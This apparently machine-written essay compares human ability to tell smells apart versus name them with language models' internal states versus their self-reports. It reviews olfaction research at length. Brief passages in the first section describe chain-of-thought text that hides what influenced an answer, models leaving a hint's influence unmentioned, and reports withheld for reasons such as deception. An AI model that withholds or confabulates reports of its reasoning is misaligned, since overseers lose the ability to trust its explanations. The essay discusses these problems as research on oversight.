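# When language models can tell internal states apart but cannot put them into words

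## Telling things apart and putting them into words

A person with a healthy nose can sniff ground cloves and aniseed with her eyes shut and tell every time that they are different spices, yet she may be unable to name either. She may still remember that one is used in baking and that the other tastes like a sweet from her childhood, and she may feel that both names are about to come to her. Psychologists call that feeling the "tip-of-the-nose" experience, and Jönsson and Stevenson discuss what people know about smells they cannot name in *Odor knowledge, odor naming, and the “tip-of-the-nose” experience*. If she sees a short list that includes "cloves" and "anise", she will probably pick the right words. Majid (2024) points out in the encyclopedia article *Smell* that people who fail to name a smell may still be able to identify it.

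Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar question. Do they act on distinctions that their own explanations leave out or cannot express? The answer matters in practice because people supervise AI systems partly by reading those explanations. A language model learns from a great deal of text to predict the next word, but it computes with numbers and turns them into words only at the end. Some differences among those numbers may affect what the model does without appearing in what it writes about itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, allows for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that "need not admit a natural human description".

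### A ladder of tasks

"Telling apart" and "putting into words" each cover several abilities, and researchers on smell have a separate test for most of them.

| Task | What the observer does | Usual test | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Notices that something is present or has changed | Find the one pen in three that holds a smell | 1 in 3 |
| Discrimination | Tells two things apart | Same or different; or odd one out of three | 1 in 2; 1 in 3 |
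| Recognition | Judges that she has met the thing before | Sort old items from new ones, half of each | 1 in 2 |
| Identification | Knows what the thing is, whether or not its name comes to mind | Pick the right label out of four | 1 in 4 |
| Naming | Produces the right word with no list | Open question | Close to 0 |
| Description | Conveys in words what the thing is like | A listener uses the description to pick the thing from a line-up | 1 in the size of the line-up |

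In the detection test in *Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method*, two of the three pens hold only solvent, and participants must choose one even when unsure. This keeps cautious people from being scored as insensitive. The discrimination test in the Sniffin' Sticks, a widely used kit that Sorokowski, Karwowski and colleagues (2019) describe in *Sex Differences in Human Olfaction*, has 16 sets of three pens, two alike and one different. According to the figures in *No Evidence That Hormonal Contraceptives Affect Chemosensory Perception*, someone with no sense of smell would get about 5 of the 16 right, and about 10 of 40 on a test with four labels per smell. The same person would score 0 on an open naming test, as *Odor naming and interpretation performance in 881 schizophrenia subjects* notes. A score of 25% is therefore no better than guessing on the four-label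 test, but shows some ability on the open naming test.

Many smell researchers use "identification" for both of the tasks listed separately in the table. They call picking from a list "cued identification" and naming "free identification". The shared term is misleading because the tasks differ enough to need separate words.

People can recognize a smell without being able to identify it. In *Odor recognition without identification*, Cleary, Konkel and colleagues had people study the names of smells, some with a scratch-and-sniff sticker, and later gave them unlabelled stickers. Even among smells they could not identify, people gave higher ratings to the ones they had studied, but only if they had smelled them during study. Description is the hardest task to score because there is no single right answer. English speakers asked to describe a smell tend to offer evaluations, metaphors and memories,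 such as "like that gum Big Red" (Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues, 2025, *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences*). The table therefore includes a listener, because a description that helps another person find the right smell conveys some information about it.

These abilities form a rough ladder. Brain damage can disrupt identification, naming and recognition memory while sparing detection and discrimination. *Remembering what the nose knows* (2012) traces this finding to work begun in 1973. The lower rungs can therefore survive without the upper ones, but the upper rungs also affect the lower ones. In *Odor quality* (1994), De Wijk and Cain gave some participants a printed list of the six smells in the experiment, including clove and licorice, and those participants became better at judging whether two bottles smelled the same. A person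 can also describe a smell she cannot name, so description is not strictly above naming.

### Measuring a model's state without asking

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each list by way of two components: attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each position separately. Barez and colleagues write the rule, leaving out a rescaling step, as

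h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is what stands at a given position after layer ℓ. That list of numbers, at one layer and one position, is an *activation*. After the last layer the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

A single number in an activation often rises for several unrelated concepts, so it seldom has one clear meaning. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are properties that the activations encode, usually as a direction in the space of all those numbers. A direction gives each number a weight, and multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results shows how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if pushing the activation along the direction also changes the model's behaviour in the matching way. They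 also cite many counterexamples to the idea that every concept has a straight direction of its own.

A *probe* is the common tool for checking whether a property is present in a model's internal states at all. A researcher might collect passages about cloves and passages about aniseed, remove both words, run the passages through the model and record the activations at one layer. She then trains a simple classifier, the probe, to sort the activations into two groups and tests it on new passages, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. She doesn't ask the model any questions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, notes that the model stays frozen throughout, so only the probe is trained.

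If the probe succeeds, the property is *decodable*, meaning that something inside the model would allow it to tell the spices apart. The result does not show that the model uses the property. Strictly speaking, it does not even show that the model tells the spices apart, because the researcher supplied the labels and the probe did the sorting.

All this is possible because a model's internal state is a set of numbers in a computer's memory. Anyone who has the model's files can save every activation and repeat the run, which no experimenter can do with a person's brain. Researchers can also learn about a model without asking it questions by measuring the probabilities it assigns to text. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each of 21 models, they computed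 which sentence the model gave the higher probability, then asked the model directly, for instance which was the better English sentence. The models scored well by both methods, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The grammatical preferences that guide a model's writing evidently differ somewhat from the ones it states.

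A *verbal report* is what a model says about its own state or reasons. It may appear in an answer or in the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A chain of thought is output like any other text from the model. A stack of layers computes each token, and the text does not show that computation. A model can still depend on its chain of thought to reach an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) isolates such cases in Qwen3-8B and finds that even then the text sometimes failed to reveal what had influenced the answer.

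### How much of a gap the tasks create

Researchers can now compare what a probe reads from a model's internal states with what the model reports, and the difference can be large. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes beat the models' own statements by 25 to 38 percentage points. Before drawing conclusions from a gap between telling states apart and putting them into words, it helps to know how large a gap can arise when nothing has gone wrong between the two.

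Suppose an observer identifies a smell correctly 80% of the time when she chooses between two candidate answers, and 17% of the time when she chooses among fifty names. Her lower score may be due entirely to having more names to choose from, with no information lost in putting the smell into words.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such choices, assumes that the evidence for each candidate answer varies from trial to trial. For a wrong candidate, the evidence follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the right candidate, it follows the same curve shifted upwards by d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the observer's sensitivity. The observer picks the candidate with the most evidence. With two candidates, she is right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. To be right 80% of the time, she needs a d′/√2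 of 0.84, which gives a d′ of 1.19.

With M candidates, the right one has to beat all M − 1 wrong ones at once. Green and Dai (1991), in *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals*, give the probability as

P(M) = ∫ φ(x − d′) · Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve. For each amount of evidence x that the right answer might have, one takes the likelihood of that amount, multiplies it by the probability that every wrong answer falls below it, and adds up the products. With d′ held at 1.19, the results are these:

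| Candidates | Guessing | Predicted correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | 25% | 61% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 6% | 32% |
| 32 | 3% | 22% |
| 50 | 2% | 17% |
| 64 | 1.6% | 15% |

The observer's sense of smell is equally good in every row. She does worse with fifty names because the strongest evidence for any of the 49 wrong names averages about 2.2 by chance, while the evidence for the right name averages only 1.19. Even an observer who chooses correctly between two names 95% of the time would choose correctly among fifty only about 53% of the time.

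Correcting for guessing does not fix the comparison. The usual correction rescales the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and perfection as 100%. This turns the 80% into 60% and the 17% into about 15%, so performance still seems to collapse.

The 17% figure depends on several assumptions. The fifty labels must be equally likely, the observer must have no favourites among them, and the evidence for each must vary independently and by the same amount. Every wrong label must also be as hard to rule out as the single wrong answer was in the two-way choice. Real smells often violate this last condition, which can raise or lower the score. Nobody confuses cloves with petrol or fish, so including those labels effectively shortens the list and raises the score. But if the two-way choice was an easy one between cloves and petrol, a list full of spices will lower the score. The formula also does not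 cover same-or-different and odd-one-out tests, which need their own formulas. Finally, it assumes that the observer has a list. In true naming, she must also search her memory for the word, and failing to find it is a real failure of retrieval, not of smell.

A raw difference between a discrimination score and a naming score proves very little. The two tasks first need to have the same items and the same number of alternatives, and to be scored with a measure such as d′ instead of percent correct. Matching them can change the result a good deal. When de Wijk and Cain gave people the six names to choose from and corrected for guessing, identification came within 10% of discrimination in young adults and within 1% in the middle-aged. A probe that sorts a model's activations into two classes has a much easier task than a model that must answer an open question, so a fair test would offer the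 model the same two options.

### Four reasons for a missing report

Suppose the tasks match and a model's report still leaves out some distinction. There are four possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

The distinction may be *absent*. Two spices smell the same to some people, and questioning them won't reveal a difference. Discrimination tests and probes are the natural way to check for this, but one failed probe is weak evidence of absence, since a probe of another kind or at another layer might have succeeded.

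A distinction may be *unmentioned*, meaning that the model has it and could put it into words, but nothing led it to do so. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looks at models whose answers were influenced by a misleading hint. When a model's reasoning text acknowledged the hint, the final answer left it out 55.4% of the time. The model cannot have lacked the words in those cases, because it had just written them. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, neither the reasoning text nor the answer acknowledged the hint, and the paper concludes that the influence there "operates below the level of verbalization". The count alone cannot establish that, because a model that could have mentioned the hint but didn't would produce the same number.

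A *withheld* distinction is one that the model could report but doesn't because of something such as an instruction, a habit from training, or an aim that disclosure would defeat. Barez and colleagues list intentions hidden from a model's outputs, including deception, among the things that most require looking inside the model. A direct question will often get the model to report a distinction it has merely left unmentioned. If the distinction is withheld, the experimenter has to remove the reason for withholding it and see whether the report changes.

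The remaining case is the *inexpressible*, a distinction that the system cannot convey in words even when someone asks well and it has every reason to answer. An example would be two industrial solvents that the woman with the two spices can always tell apart, although every description she gives of one also fits the other. A listener with the two bottles could only guess which one she meant. Even then, a week of practice with two invented names might let her label them without a mistake. Her two spices are not an example, because a printed list is enough for her to find the right words.

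In any of the four cases, the model may *confabulate* instead of saying nothing, which means it produces a fluent description of an internal state that is not based on that state. Such a description can read just like a true one.

Whether a system can express a distinction also depends on its vocabulary, the length of text allowed and its means of access to the distinction. She could not put the solvents into words with the vocabulary she had before the practice, but she could with the vocabulary she had afterwards. A difference that does not fit into one word may fit into a paragraph. A system can only describe what reaches the part of it that produces the words. Anyone who claims that a model cannot express a distinction therefore has to specify all three conditions.

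## How much better people discriminate smells than name them

In 1979 the psychologist William Cain asked people to name 80 familiar smells. They got about 60% right, a high score for this kind of test, as Young reports in *Smell's puzzling discrepancy*, a review of why people discriminate smells so well and name them so badly. Averages across experiments range from 26% to 60%. In a later study, Cain and colleagues found that children aged 8 to 14 named 50% of smells correctly, adults aged 18 to 37 named 60%, and people aged 65 to 90 named 40%. In Huisman and Majid's *Psycholinguistic variables matter in odor naming* (2018), Dutch participants smelled 24 things that are easy to find in the Netherlands and named 26.3% of them, even when the researchers counted every answer a person gave.

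The average score for naming smells depends heavily on which smells the experimenter picks. For her thesis, *Interactions with Language in Human Olfactory Perception* (2021), Cormiea had 18 people squeeze puffs of air from 36 covered bottles that held real things such as bacon, crayons, pine and canned tuna. They could guess as often as they liked, and they repeated the test on another day. Their first answers were right 31% of the time on one day and 34% on the other. Counting any correct guess raised the score to 46.9%. Nearly everyone could name banana, peanut butter and cinnamon, but almost nobody could name grass, paint, dirt or a balloon. The same smells were hard on both days (the correlation was 0.90).

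*Free odor identification engages domain-general cognitive abilities in old adults* (2025) has by far the largest of these samples. Hörberg, Olofsson and colleagues analysed how well 2,479 Swedes aged 58 and over could name 16 smells. About 45% of them named peppermint correctly, and 6% named leather. Of the errors, 66.4% were missing answers rather than wrong ones. A missing answer scores the same as a wildly wrong guess, although the person may have had a good idea that she didn't trust enough to say.

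### Choosing from a list

People identify smells much more accurately when they can see the possible answers. Those who can name half or fewer of a set of familiar smells unaided usually pick the right label at least 85% of the time. White, Cunningham and Zampini (2022), in *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?*, take the improvement as a sign that the variability of smells cannot be the only reason they are hard to name. Cormiea takes it as a hint that the difficulty may be in producing the label.

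The improvement when people choose from a list instead of naming freely is weaker evidence than it looks, because a short list raises scores by itself. By Green and Dai's formula, an observer who is right 85% of the time with four labels would be right only about 47% of the time with fifty. That is close to what people score in free naming, where they know far more than fifty names for things that smell. Some of the wrong labels in the Swedish test were also very easy to reject. For petrol, they were blackberry, pineapple and strawberry.

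Hörberg and colleagues have better evidence that naming a smell unaided and choosing its name from a list draw on different abilities. Participants first tried to name each smell and, if they failed, chose from four labels without smelling it again. The researchers then measured which other mental abilities correlated with success on each task, holding performance on the other task constant. Free naming correlated with verbal fluency (how many words a person can produce in a minute from a given letter or category), vocabulary and memory for word lists. Choosing a label correlated only with perceptual speed, such as how fast a person can cross out every 4 in rows of digits. If free naming were just the multiple-choice test with a longer list, verbal skills would probably matter to both. However, these are correlations in older people, and the researchers counted every smell that someone named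 unaided as a success on the multiple-choice test without testing it.

Capkan and Yildirim (2025), in *Cues for odor naming affect performance and brain connectivity*, had 40 Turkish speakers name 12 odours with the help of a hint instead of a list. After each sniff, participants saw either a patch of colour that matched the source or two letters of its name with blanks for the rest, then tried to name the smell. Each person got letters for six smells and colours for the other six, with the pairing reversed for half the group. Letters helped more than colours. This fits the idea that people lack the word rather than information about the source, but two letters and the right number of blanks can also let someone guess the word without smelling anything.

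### The same test with pictures

Even if naming is harder than discrimination with any sense, that doesn't explain why people are so much worse at naming smells than objects they see. Capkan and Yildirim cite naming scores of over 90% for familiar visual objects such as fruits and vehicles, against less than 50% for common smells. Someone who sees a banana and someone who smells one both have to find the word "banana" in the same vocabulary, without a list, so the number of competing words and the search through memory cannot explain the difference. People also identify the sounds of objects quickly in laboratory tests, according to *Olfactory-colour crossmodal correspondences in art, science, and design* (2020). Failing to name common objects by sight is so unusual that Hörberg and colleagues describe it as a possible sign of neurological disease.

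The comparison settles that objection, but a picture of a lemon may provide much more evidence than the smell does, because it shows the lemon's shape, colour and texture. An observer needs a d′ of about 3.7 to pick the right name from fifty 90% of the time, but only 2.1 to pick the right label from four 85% of the time. Weaker evidence from smell could therefore make naming much worse even if smells and sights were equally well connected to words. An experiment could test this by blurring the pictures until people found them as hard to tell apart as the smells, then asking for names.

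### How many smells people can tell apart

The most famous estimate of how many smells people can tell apart is a trillion, from *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli* (Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues, 2014). The researchers made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 ingredients from a stock of 128 odorous molecules and asked participants to pick the odd one out of three vials. They randomly diluted the vials by different amounts so that nobody could identify the odd one by the strength of its smell. Each of 26 people judged 260 pairs of mixtures. For 148 of the pairs, at least 14 of the 26 chose the right vial, reliably better than the one in three expected from guessing.

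The step from 148 pairs to a trillion smells was a calculation. The more ingredients two mixtures shared, the fewer people could tell them apart. From the trend, the team estimated that two mixtures of 30 had to differ in about 15 ingredients before half of the participants could reliably distinguish them. They treated that as the resolution of the nose, worked out how many mixtures lie too close together to smell different, and divided the number of possible mixtures by it:

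1.54 × 10²⁹ ÷ 8.95 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 1.72 × 10¹²

They presented the result as a lower limit.

Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, ran the same calculation on the same data and changed only minor choices, on the assumption that any additional tests would have gone like the original ones. These are some of their results for mixtures of 30:

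| Pairs tested of each kind | Significance threshold | Estimated number of distinguishable smells |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (as in the experiment) | 0.05 (as in the experiment) | 2 trillion |
| 5 | 0.05 | about 4,600 |
| 185 | 0.05 | all 1.54 × 10²⁹ |
| 20 | 0.001 | about 8,900 |

The estimate depends on the number of tests, because the method counts mixtures as distinguishable when people beat guessing by a statistically significant margin. With more tests, smaller margins become significant, so the nose's apparent resolution gets finer and the estimate grows enormously, even though people's sense of smell hasn't changed. A sound estimate would settle down as the data accumulate. Gerkin and Castro also point out that the formula gives the largest number of separate smells that could fit into the space of mixtures, so the trillion was an upper limit.

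Meister (2015), in *On the dimensionality of odor space*, tested the method on cases with known answers. He imagined a microbe that adds up the attractive and repellent ingredients of a mixture and has only three possible responses to the total. The method gives about 900 billion distinguishable smells for this microbe. For human colour vision, it gives more than 10²⁷ colours, while the accepted figure is one or two million. Meister then built a model that places every smell somewhere on a circle and adds some noise. The model reproduces the 26 participants' scores quite well, although it allows only ten smells that can all be told apart from one another. He concludes that the data are as consistent with ten distinguishable smells as with a trillion.

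Much of the disagreement is about how many independent ways smells can differ. Defenders of the trillion-smell estimate say it holds if there are at least 25 such ways, which they find plausible because the nose has about 400 kinds of receptor. Nobody has established the number, and the experiment did not measure it, so the estimate should be dropped. The experiment does still show that ordinary people told apart 148 pairs of mixtures they had no names for.

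Even a reliable count of the smells people can distinguish shouldn't be compared with a naming score. People can distinguish a million colours and have words for very few of them, yet colours aren't considered hard to name. Testing the same people on both tasks is more useful. Cormiea's 18 participants named about a third of the everyday smells. They also judged whether two blends of a pair of chemicals were the same or different, and were right 76% of the time (86% when the blends differed a lot and 62% when they were close). Subtracting one score from the other still wouldn't measure the gap between discrimination and naming, because the two tasks used different smells. When de Wijk and Cain matched the tasks, most of the gap disappeared.

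### Discrimination with and without names

Names can greatly change what people say about a smell. People who believe a mixture of acids is parmesan cheese find it much more pleasant than people who believe the same mixture is vomit. In *Odor discrimination is immune to the effects of verbal labels*, Cormiea and Fischer (2023) tested whether names also change how well people can tell smells apart. They used brown sugar and black pepper because people in their earlier work had rated the two smells as much less similar once they knew what they were smelling.

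Participants had two reference bottles, A with pure sugar and B with pure pepper. Half of them knew the names of the contents. They sniffed nine mixtures in random order, twelve times each, and said whether each was more like A or more like B. For each of the 92 people in the analysis, the researchers plotted how often that person answered "B" against the share of pepper. A steeper curve means a smaller change in the mixture was enough to change the person's answer. The slope was 0.404 for people who didn't know the names and 0.402 for people who did. Both groups got slightly better with practice, and knowing the names did not make people improve faster.

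So people can make fine distinctions between smells without help from words. This seems to contradict de Wijk and Cain, whose participants became better at same-or-different judgements when they had a list of names. Memory may explain the difference. People comparing two bottles have to remember the first smell while sniffing the second, and a name may help. Cormiea and Fischer's participants could return to the reference bottles whenever they wanted, so they had less to remember. The result also comes from a single pair of smells, and Cormiea and Fischer did not collect similarity ratings from their participants.

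### What people know about a smell they cannot name

People who cannot name a household smell can easily say whether it is pleasant, as White and colleagues note. They can also rate how strong and familiar it is, though learning the name shifts those ratings. Judgements of edibility are less dependable. Huisman and Majid's participants gave foods the lowest possible edibility rating about 13% of the time, and they named a smell correctly more often when they thought it was edible.

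Wrong names can be informative too. *Olfactory context and memory across the adult lifespan* (2026) used lavender as a background smell. Few participants identified it, but many offered "floral", "soap" or "linen". Cormiea found that 33.5% of her participants' wrong answers at least belonged to the right category, such as some kind of meat for bacon, compared with the 4.55% expected from random guesses among her categories. People may not have known they were smelling meat, though, since someone could say "beef jerky" for bacon just because the two smell alike.

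People seem to have less partial knowledge of this kind about smells than about faces. Young describes experiments by Stevenson and Mahmut (2013) in which people who could not identify a face could still recall facts associated with it, while people who could not identify a smell recalled no such facts. Cormiea's figures weaken that contrast but don't remove it, since a third of her participants' wrong answers were in the right category and two thirds were not.

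Many people nevertheless feel sure that they know the smell. Psychologists call this confidence that one knows something one cannot currently recall a *feeling of knowing*. The tip-of-the-nose state is a very strong form of it. *Odorant Normative Data for Use in Olfactory Memory Experiments* (2016) credits the term "tip-of-the-nose" to Lawless and Engen (1977).

The phrase "tip of the nose" was modelled on "tip of the tongue", but the two states differ in what a person can retrieve. Brown and McNeill, in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, read out definitions of rare English words and asked people for the words. This produced several hundred cases in which someone could not quite recall a word. People in that state often knew some of its letters, how many syllables it had and where the stress fell, and they knew more the closer they were to recalling it. *Smell Is Emotion* (2025) describes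 the difference in terms of lexical access, since a person in the tip-of-the-nose state can't retrieve any part of the word. She may be able to say that the smell is sweet and reminds her of a kitchen, but not that its name begins with C.

A person with a word on the tip of her tongue has identified the thing but can't recall its name. According to Young, Jönsson and colleagues found in 2005 that when people failed to name a smell, they more often had a general feeling of knowing it than a feeling that the name was about to come to them. The researchers concluded that people had mostly failed to identify the smell. The book chapter *Knowing what we smell* also attributes low naming scores to problems with identification rather than naming.

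People are overconfident about their ability to name smells. In Capkan and Yildirim's experiment, ratings of the tip-of-the-nose feeling were only weakly related to whether the answer was right. Someone who insists that she knows a smell may only find it familiar.

### Do laboratory tests understate naming?

Some people who work on smell think that researchers created the whole naming problem themselves. The blog post *The Alleged Limitations of Olfactory Language* (2015), on First Nerve, argues that nothing in ordinary life, where smells come with a setting, resembles sniffing a bottle and having to name its contents. Someone who notices smoke from a neighbour's garden asks whether somebody is grilling, and a friend replies that it smells like hamburgers. They have named the smell quickly and as precisely as they need to. At a fish market, people want to know whether the fish is fresh, and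 they have no use for the name of the molecule that would tell them. In *A “Misfit” Theory of Spontaneous Conscious Odor Perception (MITSCOP)*, Köster, Møller and Mojet (2014) similarly complain that a preoccupation with names has led research on smell memory to neglect memory for the smells themselves.

The argument is right about everyday life, but it doesn't fully explain the gap. A garden at dinner time, like a printed list, leaves only a few likely answers. The hour and the smoke, as well as the smell, helped the friend answer "hamburgers." Pictures in a naming test also come without a setting, yet people name over 90% of them.

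In smell experiments, people try to name the source of a smell, which is similar to recognizing a piano or a barking dog by ear. The blog post also compares naming smells with naming the musical key of a song, which almost nobody can do, and raises the question of whether that makes people bad at describing sounds. This parallel is less close because a key is an abstract property of the music.

The dissenters have a stronger case about scoring. Many experiments present a single molecule that only resembles the real smell, accept one answer, and mark "garlic" for onion as no better than "birthday cake". Cormiea's changes to the scoring show how much naming ability this can hide. White and colleagues add that people may consistently give a smell the same wrong name. Someone who always says "soap" for lavender, and never for anything else in the set, scores zero for lavender on a standard test,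 even though a listener who knew her habit could pick out the right bottle every time.

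## Why smells are hard to name

More generous scoring raises the number of correct answers, but English speakers still name far fewer smells than sights. To name a smell, a person has to identify it, retrieve the word for it and say the word. Keller (2016), in *Availability of Olfactory Information for Cognitive Processes*, sets out these steps and points out that a failed answer doesn't show which one went wrong. Researchers disagree about why smells are hard to name, mostly over which step fails.

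### Coarse information reaches the language areas

In *The muted sense*, Olofsson and Gottfried (2015) argue that smells are hard to name because of the route their signals take to the brain's language areas. Receptor cells in the nose send signals to the olfactory bulb, which passes them to the piriform cortex, the main smell area of the brain. In a passage that First Nerve quotes, they say smells and words meet at the third connection after the receptors. Visual signals first go through many more areas, which build up an object from its features. A person can identify a fox from its ears, tail and colour, whereas the brain may encode a smell as a single unit, according to a summary of the argument in the University of Cambridge's *Articulating the Olfactory*. The language areas would then receive only a rough version of the smell.

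If so, people should tend to come up with broad categories. Speed (2018) gives the example of "fruit" instead of "lemon". People's actual mistakes fit this only partly. *Odors are expressible in language* (Majid and Burenhult, 2014) lists some of the answers people gave to a lemon smell in an experiment by Engen (1987). They include "some kind of fruit", but also specific answers such as "magic marker", "berry" and the name of a lemon-scented furniture polish, which is nearly right.

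Much of the evidence about the brain comes from people with primary progressive aphasia, a form of dementia that affects language first. In *A cortical pathway to olfactory naming*, Olofsson, Rogalski and colleagues (2013) compared such patients with healthy people of the same age. Patients whose knowledge of word meanings was relatively intact were severely impaired at naming smells, but they matched smells to pictures or words almost as well as the healthy group. Patients with the semantic form of the disease, which destroys knowledge of meanings and badly shrinks the temporal pole (the front tip of the temporal lobe), did much worse on both tasks. Among the other patients, those with a thinner temporal pole found smells less familiar and were worse at matching them to pictures. Thinning in the inferior frontal gyrus, an area involved in producing speech, was associated with poorer naming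 and matching.

These results identify brain areas that people probably need to connect smells with words. They don't show that the smell information reaching those areas is coarse, least of all in a healthy brain. The patients who could match smells but not name them had evidently kept enough information about the smells but lost the ability to retrieve the words.

In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024) recorded 2,416 neurons in 17 epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains in preparation for surgery. During the recordings, the patients smelled 15 odours and one odourless control eight times each. In half of the rounds they said whether they liked the smell, and in the other half they picked its name from four labels, correctly in 74% of trials. About 40% of the neurons in the piriform cortex changed their firing depending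 on the smell, and a computer program could identify the smell from the firing.

The program predicted smells best from activity in the piriform cortex, but its accuracy there was almost unrelated to how well the patients identified the smells (a correlation of 0.14 across recording sessions). In the hippocampus, which is important for memory, the correlation was 0.50. When a patient chose the wrong label, piriform activity was usually a better predictor of the chemical in the air, and hippocampal activity was a better predictor of the label the patient chose. The piriform signal became readable about 350 milliseconds after the smell arrived, and the hippocampal signal became readable after about 1,100 milliseconds.

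So a good deal of information about a smell is present early on, and identification seems to depend on what happens to it later. That is compatible with Olofsson and Gottfried's view, which concerns the state of the information when the brain matches it to words. But it isn't a strong test of that view, because fifteen well-known smells can be easy to tell apart even from a coarse signal, and the patients never had to name a smell unaided. In the same experiment, one neuron in the amygdala, an area involved in emotion, responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. A piriform neuron did the same for liquorice, and also responded to anise. Kehl and colleagues conclude that the brain codes concepts for smells much as it does for the other senses.

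In *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, Majid (2021) concludes that the link between smells and words is probably weak in both directions. For the direction from words to smells, she notes that some brain scans show activity in the piriform cortex when people read words like "garlic", but many others show none. She also describes an experiment in which people held a word in mind while they sniffed something and later took a memory test for the smells. The word could match the smell exactly (garlic with garlic), nearly match it (onion), name something with an unrelated smell (soap) or name something with no smell (water). The type of word made no difference to their memory of the smells, although mismatched words did have an effect in the same experiment with sounds.

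In *Psycholinguistic variables matter in odor naming*, Huisman and Majid raise the possibility that a weak link between smells and words results from poor naming instead of causing it, since people who seldom connect the two would have little chance to strengthen the link. Researchers also haven't agreed on how the brain's wiring makes smells hard to name. Keller lists three other possible causes: smell signals don't pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, the right half of the brain handles most smell processing while the left handles most language processing, and smells and words may compete for the same resources. *Human olfactory consciousness and cognition* attributes many of the oddities of smell to the small amount of neocortex available to process it.

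If only coarse information about a smell reaches language, people need extra information to name it, such as a colour, or a choice between very different answers. Existing multiple-choice tests often provide such a choice. A better test would offer "lemon", "orange", "lime" and "grapefruit" to people who had already shown that they could tell the four smells apart. If they chose badly, the fine detail they use to tell the smells apart would not be reaching the words.

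### People do not know what they are smelling

Jönsson and Olsson argue in *Knowing what we smell* that people who can't name a smell usually haven't identified it, so the problem arises before they try to retrieve the word. For example, a person who can't say "cinnamon" usually hasn't worked out that the smell is cinnamon. People often report a vague feeling of knowing after a failed attempt, which fits this view.

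People's answers on a second attempt also support this. *Why human olfaction should not be modeled on theories and tasks of vision* (Møller and Köster, 2023) cites an experiment in which participants smelled the same things twice. They gave the same name both times to only about 40% of the smells they named. Someone who knew she was smelling cinnamon but couldn't recall the word would be more likely to say nothing, or to use the same substitute again, than to give two different names.

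Keller thinks people identify smells but fail to retrieve the word. He cites the tip-of-the-nose state and the fact that people often find the right name once they see a list. But a list can help with either identifying or naming a smell. The word "cinnamon" may supply the name to someone who has already identified the smell, or it may prompt someone who hasn't to sniff again and check whether it is cinnamon.

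Identification needs to be tested without words, and Keller suggests a way to do it. In a 1974 experiment, most participants could not name the smells of beer, urine or motor oil. Keller proposes asking such people which of the three they would rather drink, and predicts that they would choose the beer. They probably would, but they could do so because the other two smell nastier, without knowing what any of them was. A more informative test would use smells matched for pleasantness and ask people to put each bottle where it belongs, in a kitchen, a garage or a bathroom. The aphasia patients who matched smells to pictures did a task close to this one. Their results show that a person can identify a smell without being able to name it, though the pictures limited the possible answers just as a list of words would.

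Speed and Majid (2017) found that six people with a rare form of synaesthesia, who see colours when they smell things, named smells more accurately and consistently than 17 people without the condition. Speed and Majid suggest that the colours strengthen a person's concept of each smell, making it easier to name. But the six were also better at telling smells apart, so they may simply have had better information about the smells.

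If people struggle to name smells mainly because they can't identify them, a richer vocabulary won't help much, but clues to the source should help, such as a familiar setting or a glimpse of the object.

### The language has too few words for smells

English has many colour words, such as "red", that don't refer to a particular object, but very few smell words like this. Majid's review lists "stinky", "fragrant" and "musty" as candidates, and excludes "fruity" and "chocolatey" because they name a source. In ratings of almost 40,000 English words, people associated 74% mainly with sight and less than 1% mainly with smell. In nearly 8 million words of writing about the Lake District in England, researchers found 28,445 descriptions of sights, 1,480 of sounds and 78 of smells.

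Some other languages have many more words for smells. Jahai, the language of a group of hunter-gatherers in the mountain rainforests of the Malay Peninsula, has about a dozen basic verbs for kinds of smell. *Ltpɨt* covers various flowers, ripe fruit, perfume, soap and the bearcat, which is said to smell of popcorn. Another verb applies to petrol, smoke, bat droppings and some millipedes, and a third to a bloody smell that attracts tigers.

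Majid and Burenhult tested whether these words make smells easier to talk about. They recruited ten Jahai men and ten American men of similar age in Austin, Texas. Each participant named 80 colour chips, then 12 scratch-and-sniff smells, including cinnamon, turpentine, smoke, banana and onion. The researchers asked "What color is this?" and "What smell is this?" in the participant's own language. The smells came from an American test and were familiar to the Americans but not to the Jahai.

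The first measure was how far people agreed on a name. For each smell or colour, Majid and Burenhult computed Simpson's index,

D = Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

where n is the number of people who gave a particular name and N is the total number of answers. D is the chance that two answers picked at random are the same. If six out of ten people say "lemon" and the other four each say something different, D is (6 × 5) / (10 × 9), or 0.33. The Jahai agreed about as well on smells as on colours, with no sign of a difference between the two. The Americans agreed far less on smells than on colours, and counting all the answers they gave to each smell instead of just the first didn't change that.

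The other two measures were the length of the answers and the kind of words people used:

| | Jahai, colours | Jahai, smells | English, colours | English, smells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in letters | 4.9 | 4.6 | 14.5 | 65.9 |
| Usual kind of answer | Abstract word (99%) | Abstract word (99%) | Abstract word | Source ("like a banana") |

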